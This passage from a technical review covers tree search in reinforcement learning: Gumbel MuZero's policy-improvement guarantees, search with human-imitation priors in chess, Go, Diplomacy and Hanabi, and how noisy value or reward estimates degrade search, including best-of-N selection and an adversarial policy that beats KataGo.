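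They also tried simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of movement tasks, with camera images as input. They divided each of six continuous controls into five settings, for an effective total of 30 actions. On Cheetah Run, where a two-legged robot has to run fast, MuZero's score after 100,000 training steps depended strongly on the number of simulations, while ALL did consistently well. A comparison of final scores, averaged over three runs, shows a clear difference on only one of four tasks:

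| Task | MuZero | ALL |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 925 | 941 |
| Walker Stand | 959 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 533 | 644 |
| Cheetah Run | 887 | 882 |

All of these scores were taken after long training, in which each search supplies targets for the next prior. They don't measure how often a single search improved on its own prior, and an agent can learn well even if some of its searches make no improvement. The experiments do show that much of MuZero's weakness at 5 simulations came from how it used its search results, since ALL scored higher with the same number of simulations.

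### Choosing actions with Gumbel noise

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned AlphaZero and MuZero to guarantee policy improvement with any number of simulations, if the values are correct. The new versions, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, do this by sampling which actions to try, so even an unlikely action has some chance of being tried.

The sampling uses Gumbel noise, which the program can generate as $-\log(-\log U)$ with $U$ uniform between 0 and 1. If the program adds independent Gumbel noise $g(a)$ to the logarithm of each action's prior probability, the action with the highest sum is an exact random draw from the prior. The Gumbel-Top-k trick takes the $n$ actions with the highest sums, which is equivalent to drawing $n$ actions from the prior without replacement.

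With $n$ simulations and no more than one per action, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw $g(a)$ for every action.
2. Select the $n$ actions with the highest $g(a) + \log \pi_\theta(a)$.
3. Visit each of them once to learn its value $q(a)$.
4. Play the visited action with the highest $g(a) + \log \pi_\theta(a) + \sigma(q(a))$, where $\sigma$ is any increasing function.

The proof of improvement compares two actions under the same noise. Let $a_0$ be the action with the highest sum in step 2, which the program would have played if it had sampled from the prior. The search always visits $a_0$. If the program plays another action $b$, then $b$ had a lower sum than $a_0$ before $\sigma(q)$ was added and a higher one afterwards. So $\sigma(q(b))$ exceeds $\sigma(q(a_0))$, and since $\sigma$ is increasing, $b$ has the higher value.

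The program therefore never plays an action worse than the one the prior would have drawn with the same random numbers. Averaging over the noise gives the inequality that defines policy improvement. This argument requires step 4 to reuse the noise from step 2. With fresh noise, a high prior would favor an action twice, once in the sampling and again in the final comparison.

In the three-action example, a search with two simulations includes the third action with probability 0.49. When the action is included, its value almost always gets it selected, which explains the last row of the table. Sampling two actions from the prior with replacement and playing the better one would also be a policy improvement, but it wastes simulations on repeated actions.

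### Spending a larger budget at the root

With more simulations than sampled actions, the program can visit some actions several times, which helps because one visit gives only a rough estimate of an action's value. Gumbel MuZero allocates the visits using Sequential Halving, a method from bandit theory that compares options in rounds and drops the worse half after each one.

With a budget of 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, the search runs four rounds of about 50 simulations. All 16 actions get 3 visits each in the first round, the best 8 get 6 more, the best 4 get 12 more, and the last 2 get 25 more. The program ranks them by the sum in step 4, using the mean value so far in place of the true value, and plays the winner.

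PUCT allocates its visits differently because it is based on bandit rules designed for a high total payoff over all trials. At the root of a tree, the payoffs of trial visits are only simulated, so only the quality of the final choice matters. Sequential Halving is designed to optimize the final choice directly.

Below the root, Gumbel MuZero still uses PUCT. A version called Full Gumbel MuZero computes an improved policy $\pi'$ at each node and visits the action with the largest

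$$\pi'(a) - \frac{n_a}{1+N}$$

so that the visit shares follow $\pi'$ without random sampling. On 9x9 Go this made only a small difference.

### Filling in the values of untried actions

The search also has to supply a training target for the policy network. The simplest target is the action the program played, and Danihelka and colleagues say this would be enough for many applications. Their own target uses the values of all visited actions. It avoids the earlier mistake about untried actions by assigning them the prior's average value, $v = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) q(a)$, instead of zero. With $\tilde q$ for these completed values, the improved policy is

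$$\pi'(a) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(a)\, e^{\sigma(\tilde q(a))}$$

which has the softmax form of the policy-to-prior KL. If $v$ is exact, this is always a policy improvement, whichever actions the search has tried. To see this, let $w(a) = e^{\sigma(\tilde q(a)) - \sigma(v)}$ be the factor applied to each prior probability before normalizing. Because $q(a) - v$ averages to zero under the prior,

$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,q(a) - v \;=\; \frac{\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\big(w(a)-1\big)\big(q(a)-v\big)}{\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,w(a)}$$

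An untried action has $w(a) = 1$ and contributes nothing to the sum. A visited action has $w(a) > 1$ if its value is above average and $w(a) < 1$ if its value is below average, so no term is negative. The same conclusion follows from the published proof, which goes through the visited actions one at a time.

In practice the program doesn't know $v$, because computing it requires the values of all actions. The program estimates $v$ by blending the value network's estimate for the state with the prior-weighted average of the visited actions' values, giving the average more weight as visits accumulate. In the experiments this blend worked better than the network's estimate alone. If the blend is too high, however, a visited action that is better than average can have a value below it and lose probability. The guarantee therefore requires a correct value for the state as well as for the actions.

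### A large step after two simulations

A small budget does not force these programs to stay near the prior. Danihelka and colleagues set

$$\sigma(q) = \big(50 + \max_b n_b\big)\cdot s \cdot q$$

where $s$ is a scale. They used $s = 1$ for Go and chess, with values between 0 and 1. After a single visit to each sampled action, the multiplier on the values is already 51. If one action leads another by 0.1, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e^{5.1}$, or about 164. In the terms of regularized policy optimization, the prior weight is 1/51, about 0.02, before the search has looked at any action twice.

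In the two-move example, two simulations are enough to visit both moves. The improved policy then gives the rare move

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{5.1}}{0.99 + 0.01\,e^{5.1}} \approx 0.62$$

and the program also plays it 62% of the time. PUCT, with untried moves valued at zero, would not have visited this move for about 1,800 simulations. If the value of 0.6 is right, the large step is a good one, since it raises the expected value from 0.501 to 0.562. (With many actions, the rare one would first have to enter the sample.)

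More visits make the factor larger still. After the 200-simulation search described above, the finalists have about 46 visits each, and a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 15,000. But in short searches the constant 50 is much larger than the visit counts, so reducing the budget from 16 simulations to 2 hardly increases the prior's influence.

The training target can even raise the probability of an action that the search never tried. In the earlier example, with true values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the two simulations might visit the first two actions, which are each worth 0.1 less than the prior's average of 0.6. With that exact average filled in for the untried third action, the improved policy raises the action's probability from 20% to 98%. With the blended estimate, which is 0.53 if the value network is correct, the probability still rises to 58%. This step is in the right direction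 only because the state really is worth 0.6.

On Atari the step is much smaller, because Danihelka and colleagues used $s = 0.1$. A lead of 0.1 on the rescaled values then multiplies the odds by only about 1.7 after one visit. They note that when the values are bounded, so is the total variation between the improved policy and the prior. If the scaled values span at most 5, the odds of any group of actions can grow by a factor of at most $e^5$, which limits the total variation to about 0.85. For Go and chess, where the span is 51, the limit is practically 1.

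In tests of scales from 0.01 to 100 on Beam Rider, an Atari game in which the screen does not show everything the agent needs to know, large scales gave worse results. They make the program follow its value estimates and neglect the prior. On 9x9 Go, where the whole position is visible, raising the constant from 50 to as much as 50,000 made little difference. The same improvement proof applies to both games, although large steps hurt results only on Beam Rider.

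### Go, chess and Atari with small budgets

On 9x9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues trained agents with 2, 4, 16, 32 and 200 simulations per move and tested them all with 800. MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably even with 2. Each result comes from two training runs. In the larger experiments, with 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded MuZero on 19x19 Go and did no worse than AlphaZero on chess.

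On Ms. Pacman, with ten runs per setting, MuZero failed to learn with 4 or fewer simulations, but Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. Agents with 18 or fewer simulations did not use Sequential Halving, because they visited each sampled action once, so the sampling and the final choice were enough to explain the result.

The Go comparison also included two variants that replace the visit counts at the root with an exactly regularized policy. TRPO MuZero penalizes the prior-to-policy KL, as PUCT implicitly does, and MPO MuZero penalizes the policy-to-prior KL. Both used completed values, which give untried actions a sensible value. According to Danihelka and colleagues, neither variant would produce a policy improvement without them. In their discussion, they draw no conclusion about which KL direction works better.

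Using fewer simulations makes training much faster. If the training hardware isn't the bottleneck, a training step on 9x9 Go takes about a sixth as long with 32 simulations as with 200, and about a twenty-fourth as long with 4.

*MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) used an independent implementation to compare AlphaZero and MuZero with their Gumbel versions on 9x9 Go and Othello. The original versions were trained with 200 simulations and the Gumbel versions with 2 or 16, and every agent was tested with 400. On Go, the agents trained with 200 simulations were the strongest. Gumbel AlphaZero learned slowly with 2 simulations but ended up about as strong as with 16. Gumbel MuZero with 2 simulations was the weakest of the six agents, perhaps because two simulations were too few for learning both how the game works and how to play it.

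Tiny budgets did better in Othello, where training with 2 simulations worked as well as training with 16, or slightly better. Wu and colleagues also compared three Othello agents given the same training time. In that time, Gumbel AlphaZero with 2 simulations completed 972,000 training steps, while AlphaZero with 200 simulations completed 60,000. The two reached similar strength, so using 2 simulations gave less improvement per step, but the extra steps made up for it.

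On 57 Atari games, MuZero with 50 simulations had the best average score in 40 games, Gumbel MuZero with 18 in 10, and Gumbel MuZero with 2 in 13, counting ties. These figures don't isolate the effect of the Gumbel method, because Wu and colleagues did not train ordinary MuZero with 2 or 18 simulations. In the shooting game Phoenix, the agent with 2 simulations scored higher than the one with 50. The agent with 50 learned to hide at the edge of the screen, where it survived longer but couldn't defeat the final enemy, while the agent with 2 kept moving into danger and so found a way to win more points.

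A recent extension applies the method to robots with many continuous controls. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) divides each control into 31 settings and uses Gumbel noise to pick a handful of candidate actions. After a first search it shifts the policy towards the best candidate, samples new candidates around it and searches again. The paper tests three budgets on simulated humanoids:

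| Candidates and simulations per round | Stand | Walk | Run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 375 | 406 | 109 | 297 |
| 4 and 8 | 772 | 790 | 221 | 594 |
| 8 and 16 | 904 | 912 | 369 | 728 |

The agent still learns with the smallest budget, but it scores less than half as much as with the largest. The type of policy also matters. An otherwise matched agent with a Gaussian policy, the usual choice for continuous controls, scored 764, 762 and 231 with 8 candidates and 16 simulations. The new method scored about the same with half that budget.

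The paper claims no policy improvement for the repeated search. Each round keeps the best candidate from the one before, so the best estimated value can't fall as long as the scoring stays fixed. Changing estimates and later training can still make the agent worse. On a harder set of 14 humanoid tasks, the average normalized score rose from 0.67 with one round to 0.74 with two, then fell to 0.69 with four, even though four rounds use twice as much search as two. (The standard deviations are about 0.04, so the decline is uncertain.)

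### Where the benefit of search appears

A search can help in training, by supplying better targets and better games to learn from, or at the moment of play. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* separates these uses in MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, 9x9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three robot tasks. In the scores below, 0% is a randomly initialized policy and 100% is full MuZero:

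| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None; one step of lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both during training, none at test time | 90.3% |
| During training and at test time | 100% |

Search therefore helps mostly during training, by improving the policy network. Search at test time added little on most tasks. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a robot task with rare rewards. Trees only two steps deep were enough for reasonable results even on Go and Sokoban. Training with more simulations helped overall, but too many hurt performance on several tasks. In an experiment on Ms. Pacman that used softmax targets instead of visit counts, two simulations were enough to learn well.

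Schrittwieser and colleagues had already tested trained MuZero networks with different amounts of search. On Go, longer searches kept helping up to 10 seconds per move, although the network had trained with about 0.1 seconds. On Atari, the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero still did well when it played from the prior alone, and they suggest this is because the policy network had by then absorbed the benefits of search.

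A search may therefore improve only slightly on its prior either because the search is ineffective or because the prior has already learned from thousands of earlier searches. The second explanation is possible even with few simulations, since MuZero learned an effective policy on Ms. Pacman when trained with only 6, though more simulations gave much higher scores.

*On the role of planning* also increased the test budget to 625 simulations, well beyond what most of the agents had trained with. On the seven tasks other than Go, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below that of the normal budget. Replacing MuZero's learned model with the real simulator removed the decline, but the median gain over the normal budget was only about 2 points. On unfamiliar mazes in a simplified Pac-Man, search with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations and then hurt sharply. With the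 real simulator, the decline began only at 3,125 simulations. Search eventually hurt even with an exact model of the game because it still relied on a value network and a prior that had learned from other mazes.

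## Search around a policy that imitates humans

Most of the experiments so far used a prior trained on the program's own games. A prior trained on human games allows a more direct test of whether a small search keeps the character of the policy it starts from. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from human games in which the program's top choice is the move the person played.

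*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the Maia networks, the best-known imitation policies in chess. Maia has much the same design as AlphaZero's network but learns to predict the next human move instead of the best one. Its developers found that adding a tree search of 10 simulations made the predictions worse, so Maia plays without search. Jacob and colleagues later tried a different range of search settings and found that search improved the predictions.

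### Fifty simulations with Maia and a Go network

The chess tests used three Maia networks, one each for players rated about 1100, 1500 and 1900 on the website Lichess. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where 2500 is roughly grandmaster level. Each network was trained on about 10 million games. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. Every search used ordinary PUCT with 50 simulations, including the one that evaluates the root, and only the exploration constant $c$ varied.

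| | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Maia1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy, Maia1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Accuracy, Maia1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Accuracy, Go network | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Win rate against Maia1900 without search | | 72.2% | 79.5% | 88.0% | 92.2% | 94.4% |
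| Win rate against the Go network without search | | 73.2% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |
| Final prior weight, without extra counts | | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

(The standard error of the accuracies is about 0.1 points. Values run from −1 to 1, so the usual $c$ of 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to 2.5 here. The last row is $c/\sqrt{49}$.)

All four networks predict human moves better with a small search than with none, and the search also makes them much stronger. At $c = 1$, Maia1900 with search wins 92% of its games against Maia1900 without it and matches human moves slightly more often. The Go network shows the same pattern, with a win rate of 95%.

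The same number of simulations can also make the program less human-like, depending on $c$ and the prior. With 50 simulations, lowering $c$ from 2 to 0.5 takes Maia1900 from 1.1 points above its prior's accuracy to 0.8 points below. Maia1100 loses 3.7 points at $c = 0.5$ and is already less accurate than its prior at $c = 2$, the best setting for Maia1900.

The penalty weight accounts for this. Suppose two moves have equal priors and one has a value 0.2 higher than the other. The regularized optimum gives the better move a probability of 53% at $c = 10$ and 85% at $c = 0.5$. Lowering the weight by the same factor of 20 without changing $c$ would require 400 times as many simulations, or about 20,000.

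Jacob and colleagues take this account from Grill and colleagues but print the formula differently. They add the divergence to the value instead of subtracting it, and they make its weight proportional to $c\sqrt N$. As printed, the formula would reward the search for moving away from its prior, and the reward would grow as the search got longer. Both differences are evidently slips, because Jacob and colleagues also write that a very large $c$ approximates the prior, and their appendix gives a weight that falls as $N$ grows. Grill and colleagues' formula is the one that follows from the PUCT rule.

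### Stronger players and slower games

Search helps more when the program predicts stronger players. At the best setting for each network, the gain is 0.2 points for Maia1100, 0.5 for Maia1500 and 1.1 for Maia1900. Each network also gains more from search when it predicts players rated above those it learned from.

The gain also depends on thinking time. For players rated about 1900, it is 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. The standard error of the second figure is about 0.6, because few games in the test set were that slow. For players rated about 1500, the gain rises from 0.2 to 0.7 points.

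Jacob and colleagues attribute both patterns to planning. Stronger players look further ahead, and all players look further ahead when they have more time, so a program that looks ahead a little resembles them more closely than one that only recognizes positions. This would also explain why Maia1900 is weaker than the people it imitates in all but the fastest games. But a program can be strong without playing like a human. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, matched the professionals' moves only 35% to 43% of the time, depending on the size of its network.

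If this is right, search adds something that the imitation policy was missing. The prior only approximates human play, so departing from it can match people better than staying as close to it as possible. But this applies only to departures that resemble human planning, and the falling accuracy at low $c$ shows that search also makes departures that don't.

### The whole distribution of moves

Accuracy depends only on the program's top choice. In an appendix, Jacob and colleagues also report cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the program gives to the move the person played. Lower is better. They scored the regularized optimum, computed after each search, instead of the visit shares, because a single human move with no visits would make the average infinite.

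For this they dropped the extra count per action. On a Go board, the extra counts would have far outnumbered the 49 real visits, so the optimum would have matched the search less accurately.

| | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1500 | 1.476 | 1.469 | 1.465 | 1.470 | 1.504 | 1.598 |
| Maia1900 | 1.440 | 1.429 | 1.422 | 1.418 | 1.443 | 1.529 |
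| Go network | 1.388 | 1.362 | 1.359 | 1.362 | 1.391 | 1.478 |

A cross-entropy of 1.440 means the program gave the human move a geometric mean probability of 23.7%, and 1.418 means 24.2%. Moderate search therefore improves the whole distribution slightly, but this improvement ends sooner than the improvement in accuracy. At $c = 1$, Maia1900 and the Go network still pick the human move more often than they do without search, but their cross-entropy is no better. These are also the settings with win rates above 90%, so the largest gains in strength that preserve accuracy do not make the rest of the distribution more human.

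Jacob and colleagues also repeated the matches at a temperature of 0.3 for both sides. For Maia1900, the win rate of the search at $c = 10$ fell from 72% to 62%, whereas at $c = 1$ it stayed at about 93%. Part of the advantage at $c = 10$ probably comes from avoiding blunders rather than from looking ahead. A search with 50 simulations never visits most of the unlikely moves, so it avoids blunders that the network makes when it samples from its full distribution. A low temperature prevents many of the same blunders.

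### An explicit penalty for Diplomacy and Hanabi

Tree search of this kind does not work in games where players move at the same time or hide information. In Diplomacy, for example, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously, so the value of an order depends on what the other six are likely to do. For this setting, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL-hedge, an algorithm that makes the implicit penalty explicit.

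piKL-hedge simulates many rounds of the same turn. In each round every player samples an action, learns how each of its own actions would have scored against the others' choices, and updates its policy. The policy approaches the softmax that belongs to the policy-to-prior KL, with the imitation policy as the prior and the average scores so far as the values. The weight $\lambda$ stays fixed however many rounds the algorithm runs.

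With $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL-hedge predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 21% against six copies of that policy, where equal strength would give 14%. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored 53% and predicted people better than the same algorithm without a penalty, which scored 47%. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone.

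The effect of the weight $\lambda$ is clearest in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Jacob and colleagues again used a softmax weighted by the imitation policy, and they gave every search 10,000 rollouts per move, so only $\lambda$ varied. The imitation policy alone predicted 63.6% of human moves. The search predicted 62.4% with $\lambda = 2$, 56.0% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and only 25.3% with no penalty.

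In self-play with both players searching, a moderate penalty also gave better results than none. The average score out of 25 was 8.8 for the imitation policy alone, 20.2 for search without a penalty and 23.1 for search with $\lambda = 0.5$. This is probably because each player searches as if its partner followed the imitation policy, and the penalty keeps the partner's play closer to that policy.

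*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL from planning to self-play training. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, plays the version of Diplomacy without communication. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. The human policy helped Diplodocus win in games with people because the agent needs to predict their moves accurately.

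### Human-like chess and Go since then

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) builds on the chess result by modeling each player as a PUCT search that stops after some number of nodes. That number is an unknown trait of the player, so the model averages over its possible values. On this view, a small budget is part of what makes a search human-like.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested the approach against people. Their program, Allie, is a language-model-style network that learned from 91 million online games to predict moves, thinking times and results. One version searches with 50 simulations on every move. Another searches longer where it expects a person to think longer, with 50 simulations on average, and raises $c$ with the square root of the budget so that $c/\sqrt N$ stays the same. (The paper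 follows Grill and colleagues but prints the KL in the opposite direction, as policy-to-prior.)

| Version of Allie | Move-matching accuracy | Average gap in strength to its opponents | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 127 | 2136 |
| 50 simulations on every move | 55.9% | 80 | 2318 |
| 50 simulations on average | 55.9% | 49 | 2528 |

(The last two columns are in Elo points. They come from a study of 7,483 online games, which included two other programs or settings.)

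Search again made the program much stronger without lowering its accuracy, and at ratings of about 2300 and above it improved the predictions. The two versions that search match human moves equally often but differ by 210 points against the strongest opponents, so accuracy does not measure some differences in play that decide games.

In the most recent of these programs, *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), search no longer determines the move by itself. *Matilda* starts from Maia-3, the newest Maia network. The conventional engine Stockfish scores the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, and a small network trained on human games sets how far to adjust their probabilities. Moves outside the top 16 change probability only when the total is rescaled to one, so a high engine score can never lift an obscure move past the others. The top 16 include the move the person played in over 99% of positions.

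Carlson reports that cross-entropy improved by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800, but by 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 22% for those above 3000. In a comparison of otherwise identical models, the engine's scores accounted for most of the gain above 2800. Their contribution was largest, at 41%, where Maia-3's most probable move failed tactically and the player avoided it. Replacing Stockfish with Lc0 at 800 nodes per search gave nearly the same results up to a rating of 3000.

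In a version for Go, search did not improve predictions of strong amateurs' play and improved predictions of professionals' play by about 2%. The gain for professionals is similar in games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so their study of Go programs in between does not explain it. These results fit the idea that search helps to predict people who calculate. But they are weak evidence about PUCT, because Matilda learns from human games when to rely on the engine, whereas PUCT applies one rule in every position whether or not people would follow it.

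Carlson also found that chess engine accounts and accounts flagged by Lichess for breaking its rules made up 76% to 98% of the unfiltered data above a rating of 3000. A network trained on those games without filtering would mostly imitate engines. How close a search stays to human play depends first on how close its prior is to human play.

### Moves that the accuracy figures miss

Predicting the most common human move is a weak test for rare and harmful moves. *Maia-2* (2024) points out that perfect accuracy is far out of reach, since even the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position. In these experiments, the program's top choice differs from the person's move in more than 40% of positions. Accuracy counts all of these differences equally, whether the program chose an equally good move or a losing one.

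Suppose a search makes a disastrous move in one position out of a thousand. This lowers its accuracy by at most 0.1 points, which is no more than the standard error in the first table and a small fraction of the 1.1 points that Maia1900 gains. But over 40 moves, it affects about 4% of games.

Like the prior-to-policy KL, cross-entropy hardly penalizes a program for adding inhuman moves. If a program shifted 1% of its probability in every position to a move that nobody would play, its cross-entropy would rise by $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01. That is less than half of what Maia1900 gains from search at $c = 2$.

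The searches also had little chance to reach such moves. Jacob and colleagues give an untried move the average value of the tried ones, so within 49 visits the search tries only moves with a prior of roughly 2% or more. The threshold is higher at low $c$ if the leading move is better than average. The loss of accuracy at $c = 0.5$ therefore comes mainly from shifting probability among moves that were already plausible under the prior, and the experiments barely test what the search does with a very unlikely move that has a high estimated value.

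The test positions also all come from human games. After making one unusual move, a program may face positions unlike any in the test set, which the accuracy figures do not cover. Reports from Allie's opponents suggest that averages can hide such errors. Many complained of blunders late in the game, although Zhang and colleagues found that the program's accuracy rises as games progress.

Win rates reflect how a program plays in the positions it reaches, and in chess a disastrous move usually loses the game. Maia1900 with search at $c = 1$ won 92% of the points against its own prior, so it could not have made such moves often. But it could have made one in 4% of games, because those losses would fit within the 8% of points that it dropped.

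## What search does with wrong value estimates

The regularized optimum is optimal only for the search's own value estimates, and the proof that Gumbel MuZero improves on its prior assumes that those estimates are correct. However, value networks make errors, and the search shifts probability towards actions with high estimates, some of which are high only because the network overestimates the action's value.

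### Choosing the highest estimate favours errors

Suppose one familiar action is worth 0.5, which the network estimates exactly, and all the others are unfamiliar and worth 0.4. The estimates of the unfamiliar actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A program that takes the action with the highest estimate then gets these results on average:

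| Unfamiliar actions | Chance of choosing one | Estimated value of the choice | True value of the choice | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.508 | 0.484 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.535 | 0.442 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.559 | 0.418 | 0.14 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 0.651 | 0.400 | 0.25 |

Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high because it is the highest partly through luck. As the program compares more actions, the estimated value of the one it chooses rises while the actual value falls. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

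The prior reduces the effect by an amount that depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose the familiar action has a prior of 0.99, a hundred unfamiliar actions share the remaining 0.01 equally, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. With correct values, the PUCT optimum gives the hundred actions a combined probability of 0.3%. With the noisy estimates, the highest-valued unfamiliar action has an estimate about 0.15 above the familiar action's, and the optimum gives that single action about two thirds of the probability.

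Under the policy-to-prior KL, the hundred actions together get about 1% of the probability, compared with 0.14% if the values are correct. This penalty is much safer here, but the bias remains because the softmax weights each action by the exponential of its estimate. The errors average to zero, but their exponentials average to more than one. For normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average factor is $e^{\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)}$, which is $e^2$ or about 7.4 in this example.

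All this assumes that the search has value estimates for all hundred actions. A small PUCT search would not have them, because each action has a prior of only 0.0001. Even if an action's estimate starts at the value of the familiar action, PUCT would first visit it only after about 10,000 simulations.

### Deeper search and wider search

More simulations can correct an error or introduce a new one. They let the search evaluate positions further ahead, which can correct a mistaken first estimate. They also add actions that a shorter search would have left out. These are usually the actions the network has seen least, so its value estimates for them may be wrong.

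Both effects appear in the earlier example with four moves, where A, B and C are worth 0.5 and D has a prior of 0.1. D gets its first visit on simulation 32, so a shorter search never tries it. Suppose D is really worth 0.4 but its first evaluation is 0.9. If later evaluations return 0.4, D gets the next three visits, its mean falls to 0.525, and the search goes back to the other moves. After 100 simulations D has 8 visits, slightly below its prior share. But if the network overestimates every position after D by the same amount, every evaluation returns 0.9 and D has 69 visits after 100 simulations.

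Extra depth therefore helps if the errors in successive positions are largely independent. Even then, the averages may keep some bias. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren and colleagues point out that an action often has the most visits partly because its early estimates looked good. Its mean is then biased upward, a winner's curse that does not shrink like $1/N$. They give this as a reason for a training choice and do not measure how large the bias is.

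In two-player games, the opponent's moves can partly offset the bias, because when the search picks moves for the opponent, it tends to pick ones whose value to the opponent is overestimated. Single-agent tasks have no such offset.

### Best-of-N selection: more width, no extra depth

Best-of-N selection in language models can be used to test the effect of search width alone. A program draws $N$ responses from a language model, scores each one once with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model estimates the quality of a response, so it corresponds to the value network in tree search.

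*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on responses from the original language model. $\varepsilon$ can be small even when the errors on rare responses are large, because a response with probability $p$ contributes only $p$ times its squared error to the mean. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the score of a response with probability 0.01 can be wrong by 0.2, and the score of a response with probability 0.0004 can be wrong by 1.

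This limits every selection method, however much computation it uses. Huang and colleagues define the coverage $C$ of a target policy as the average, over the target's own responses, of their probability under the target divided by their probability under the original model. If the target always gives one response that the original gives with probability $p$, then $C = 1/p$. They prove that for any method, and any $C$ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there are cases in which the method falls short of the target by at least

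$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For a response with probability 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this is 0.05.

Best-of-N makes each response at most $N$ times as likely as before. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error in the chosen response's score is then at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this bound is 0.04 for $N = 4$ and 0.2 for $N = 100$. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does get worse once $N$ passes a threshold. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. When they added a penalty on the chi-squared divergence (also called Pearson's divergence), accuracy did not fall as $N$ grew.

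These results carry over best to Gumbel MuZero with one visit per action, which, like best-of-N, samples actions from the prior and compares a single estimate of each. They carry over less well to PUCT, which tries actions in order of prior probability, so a small search reaches fewer rare actions. PUCT also revisits promising actions, which best-of-N cannot do.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a method closer to tree search. A language model writes solutions step by step. After each step, a verifier scores the partial solutions and the program keeps the highest-scoring eighth. The paper compares this beam search with independent sampling of the same number of complete solutions, and counts a problem as solved if at least one solution is correct.

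| Problems from the MATH benchmark | Lead of search with 1 solution | Lead of search with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

(In percentage points, for a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer.)

In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the verifier had at some step rejected every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. The decline was steepest on hard and unfamiliar problems, where search would be most useful. However, beam search, unlike PUCT, can never return to a path it has dropped. The scoring also favours independent samples, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 32 solutions is correct, even if the program could not tell which one. The results are therefore good evidence that selection by an imperfect scorer can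 get worse with scale, but a poor guide to how quickly this would happen in PUCT.

### Attacks on Go programs that search

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how well search depth corrects errors in KataGo, a PUCT program. They trained an opponent to beat KataGo by exploiting its mistakes. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

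| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but very slowly. Going from 4,096 to 10 million visits multiplies the computation by about 2,400, to more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of its games. The cause was the value network, which typically gave KataGo a winning chance of over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Looking several moves ahead did not correct this because the network misjudged those positions too, as in the version of the four-move example where every evaluation of D returns 0.9.

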